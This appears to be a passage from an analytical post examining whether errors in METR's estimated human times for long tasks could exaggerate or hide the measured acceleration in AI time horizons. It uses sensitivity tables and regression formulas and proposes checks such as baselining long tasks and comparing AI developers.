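|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2 seconds) | 13.2 doublings | 187 days | 202 days (+8%) | 174 days (−7%) |
| GPT-4 1106 (3.6 minutes) | 6.5 doublings | 116 days | 137 days (+18%) | 100 days (−13%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) | 2.4 doublings | 113 days | 193 days (+71%) | 80 days (−29%) |

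Halving one horizon would slow the estimated growth between February and November 2025 to roughly the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days. Doubling that horizon would make growth over those months appear more than twice as fast as the long-run rate.

These are two-point calculations, and a regression over many AIs softens them. With n AIs evenly spaced in time, an error of one doubling in the newest horizon changes the fitted growth over the whole period by

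6(n − 1)/(n(n + 1)) doublings

For two AIs, this is one doubling. For 11 AIs, the number METR counts as state of the art in TH1.1, it is 0.45 doublings. Halving Opus 4.5's horizon would therefore lengthen the doubling time since late 2023 by about 8% with 11 AIs, rather than 18% with two.

A regression over a single year gives no such protection, because it includes too few AIs. TH1.1 has four frontier AIs from 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A line fitted to all four gives a doubling time of 120 days. Halving Claude Opus 4.5's horizon raises the doubling time to 203 days, an increase of 69%.

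Doubling times for single years are nonetheless common in discussions of AI progress. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. About 220 days of 2025 had passed when GPT-5 came out. In that time, the horizon would double 1.6 times at the 2025 rate and 1.2 times at the 2024 rate. Overestimating the newest horizon by about 36% would produce that difference.

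### How far could a shared error move a horizon?

Halving a horizon is a harsh test. Even if every task recorded at eight hours or more really took half as long, the horizon would fall by less than half, because the fitted curve also depends on the shorter tasks.

The next table shows how much METR would overestimate each horizon if it had recorded all tasks above a certain length at twice their true length. It assumes that tasks are spread evenly in log time from one second to 30 hours and that all AIs have a slope of 0.87.

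| Where the twofold error starts | GPT-4 1106 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | Effect on doubling time from GPT-4 1106 | Effect on doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1% | 8% | 22% | +4% | +8% |
| 1 hour | 7% | 39% | 66% | +11% | +12% |

The last two columns show how much longer the true doubling time up to Opus 4.5 would be than the measured one. Overestimating tasks of one hour and up raises Opus 4.5's horizon by two thirds, but it also raises Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by more than a third, and only the difference affects measured growth. Under these assumptions, even if all tasks above eight hours were overestimated tenfold, the true doubling time for 2025 would be only about 20% longer than measured.

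If each AI has its own slope, as in the official TH1.1 fits, a twofold error in the human times of tasks longer than eight hours lengthens Opus 4.5's horizon by about a third instead of 22%, and changes the 2025 doubling time by roughly 14%. The effect on the doubling time is larger than in the table, but still far smaller than 71%.

The effect of these errors will grow as horizons rise. At a horizon of 12 hours, the same twofold error above eight hours adds 31% even with a shared slope, because more of the tasks that determine the horizon are long. Cotra, who works at METR, cites the guessed times of long tasks as one reason not to take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

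### Where the speed-up on TH1.1 comes from

The fastest growth on TH1.1 happened at horizons well below eight hours. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has a horizon of about 5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes 287 days later, which is one doubling every 80 days. From there to Claude Opus 4.5, growth slowed to one doubling every 113 days. Misjudged eight-hour tasks barely affect the estimated horizon of an AI at 5 or 60 minutes, so they can explain little of the growth in the faster period.

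For errors in task times to explain the whole speed-up, they would have to make Opus 4.5's horizon almost nine times too long relative to GPT-4o's. The two models came out 560 days apart, and the recorded horizon doubled 6.0 times between them. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, it would have doubled 2.9 times. If GPT-4o's horizon of 5 minutes is right, Opus 4.5's true horizon would then be 36 minutes, which is not credible given how many tasks of an hour or less have measured times.

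The change from TH1 to TH1.1 supports the same conclusion. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. Most of the change came from the older AIs, even though TH1.1 added many long tasks with estimated times. Recorded growth between GPT-4 1106 and Opus 4.5 increased from 5.1 doublings in TH1 to 6.5 in TH1.1. The drop in GPT-4 1106's horizon contributed 1.2 doublings of that increase, and the rise in Opus 4.5's contributed only 0.15.

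GPT-5 is a partial exception. Its horizon rose by 55%, and long tasks may have played a larger part in that.

METR attributes the changes in individual horizons mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It attributes a smaller share to the software that runs the AIs, which METR changed at the same time from its own system, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. To check the effect of this change, METR ran five AIs on the TH1 tasks with both systems.

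| AI | TH1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1 tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Only GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria. The switch from Vivaria may have affected GPT-4o more than METR's general conclusion suggests. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 on the same tasks, and then only to about 5 on the new suite. Part of the first drop may be chance, because METR found much smaller differences between the two systems when it ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on the new tasks. The switch can't explain the 35% fall in the first GPT-4's horizon, because METR ran that model on the new tasks with Vivaria before the model became unavailable.

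The revised human times probably contributed little to the shift METR observed. METR changed the times for 26 tasks, and also changed the definitions of 13 of those tasks. If all 26 times had changed by a factor of two in the same direction, the average change across 228 tasks would be 0.11 doublings. Even if all 26 were close to GPT-4 1106's horizon, where the fit depends on the equivalent of about 100 tasks, the shift would be around 0.3 doublings, a quarter of what METR observed.

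METR's published comparison doesn't separate the effect of revising task times from the effect of adding, altering and removing tasks. Its data on both suites are public, so an analyst could isolate part of the first effect by refitting the TH1.1 results with the old times for the 13 tasks whose definitions stayed the same. This would show how sensitive the trend is to corrections METR has already made, but not to errors it hasn't found.

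The new doubling time lies inside TH1's interval of 129 to 211 days. But as METR points out, that interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap heavily. TH1.1 kept 155 of the 170 original tasks, some in altered form, and these make up two thirds of the new suite. A change of 34 days is therefore more surprising than the interval suggests.

### Tasks that take days or weeks

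In TH2, the problem extends to most of the suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge that most of TH2's human times are estimates. Recent AIs such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double roughly every 110 days (3.6 months). That is faster than the TH1.1 trend since 2023 but slower than the one since 2024.

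The more estimated task times a suite contains, the more a bias shared by those estimates matters. If every task time were off by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. But the error probably differs between short and long tasks when the short times come from timed attempts and the long ones from expert judgement.

How much the 3.6-month estimate could change depends on the period it covers. The table applies the earlier formula, assuming that the horizons are correct at the start of the period and that the error has reached its full size by the end.

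| Error in the newest horizons | Over 1 year | Over 2 years | Over 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× too long | 6.9 months | 4.7 months | 4.3 months |
| 2× too long | 5.1 months | 4.2 months | 4.0 months |
| 1.5× too long | 4.4 months | 3.9 months | 3.8 months |
| 1.5× too short | 3.1 months | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 2× too short | 2.8 months | 3.1 months | 3.3 months |
| 3× too short | 2.4 months | 2.9 months | 3.1 months |

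For a true doubling time of 196 days to appear as 3.6 months in a one-year trend, the newest horizons would have to be 2.8 times too long. People could conceivably misjudge the length of week-long tasks by a factor of three, so a speed-up seen in one year's data could be an artefact. In a three-year trend, the newest horizons would have to be about 21 times too long, so a speed-up that lasted three years could be an artefact only if the estimates were wildly wrong.

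It is also harder to decide what counts as a single task when the work is long, which is rarely a problem for ten-minute tasks. METR counts only coherent units of work that can't easily be split, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. Much long work can be partly split. A two-week software project may contain parts that several people could do at once, and its recorded length depends on how the estimator treats those parts.

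Estimates of human task time also depend on how much feedback the person is assumed to get. METR's tasks are self-contained, but METR notes that most work lasting months requires collaboration, and that it is unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon should match a person who gets feedback from a manager or one who works alone. The same ambiguity affects a two-week task. An expert who assumes that a colleague would notice a wrong turn on the second day will give a much shorter time than one who assumes that nobody would notice until the second week. If short and long tasks are estimated under different conventions, the trend bends even though each estimate is reasonable.

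Checking the estimates would be expensive but feasible. To detect a shared bias of a factor of two, METR would need a reliable average of the gap between estimated and measured times, not an accurate time for each task. Given the noise levels METR has found, successful baselines on about 10 to 15 long tasks would put a twofold bias two standard errors from zero. At 40 hours each, that is 400 to 600 hours of paid work, plus the cost of failed attempts. METR would have to choose the tasks at random before anyone knew which ones people could finish, because the tasks people complete are likely to be those that turn out shorter than expected.

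### Exaggerated or hidden?

Overestimated long tasks exaggerate an acceleration, and underestimated ones hide it. There are reasons to expect errors in both directions.

The main reason to expect overestimates is classical error, which exaggerates the longest recorded times. The study of AIs working without written reasoning weakly supports this, because its doubling time was longer when its data included only measured times.

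Estimates for long tasks could also be too short because of the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. An expert who imagines how a two-week task would go can easily leave out debugging and dead ends. Researchers may be less prone to this when they estimate someone else's work, and even less so when they base their estimates on similar completed tasks. The few long tasks with baselines may also have recorded times that are too short, because METR leaves out people who gave up.

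Measures that don't use human task times can help show whether an acceleration is real. Nguyen and Fithian describe one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks using item-response theory. It doesn't convert the result into an external unit such as hours, so errors in METR's task lengths can't affect it.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment in which METR used this index to measure progress at Anthropic. Capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Guessed task times therefore don't fully explain the acceleration.

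Errors in the long task times could also be hiding an acceleration. If progress has doubled in speed since October 2025, one might expect horizons to double in well under the 89 days measured on TH1.1 from 2024, but the doubling time on TH2 is 110 days. This mismatch could arise because long tasks were recorded as too short. It could also arise because the index covers only one company in this assessment, because its points need not correspond to a fixed number of doublings, or because the two suites contain different tasks. The mismatch is therefore a reason to check the long estimates for errors in both directions, but it is not evidence that they are too short.

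The research group Epoch AI also found that AI progress had accelerated on three metrics, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which AIs work without external tools, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which made a change harder to detect. A real acceleration on METR's tasks would fit this pattern, because most of them are software tasks whose answers a program can check.

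METR's own data allow a more direct test. Nguyen and Fithian plot AIs' chance of success at fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against release date. In a model with a shared slope, each doubling of the horizon raises the log odds of success by the same amount at every task length. An analyst could fit the model only to tasks with baselines below eight hours and check whether success on one-hour tasks improved faster in 2025 than before. If it did, misjudged long tasks could not be the reason. This test works only while AIs still fail a fair share of the shorter tasks. With a slope of 0.87, an AI with a 12-hour horizon should succeed on 90% of one-hour tasks, and one with a 40-hour horizon on 96%, which leaves few failures for measuring further progress.

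Comparing developers would also help show whether a speed-up is real. Errors in human times depend on task length rather than date, so they would make every developer's AIs appear to speed up on reaching the same horizon, even those that reach it a year later. If all developers sped up at about the same date but at different horizons, errors in human times would be hard to accept as the cause. If lagging developers sped up later, at the same horizon as the leaders, the cause would be ambiguous, because they also adopt the leaders' training methods later.

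None of these tests can show whether a bend beyond the current range of measured times comes from the estimates or from the tasks themselves. If week-long tasks were hardly more difficult for AIs than two-day tasks, horizons could rise quickly from two days to a week, even if the human times were exactly right and AI ability improved steadily.
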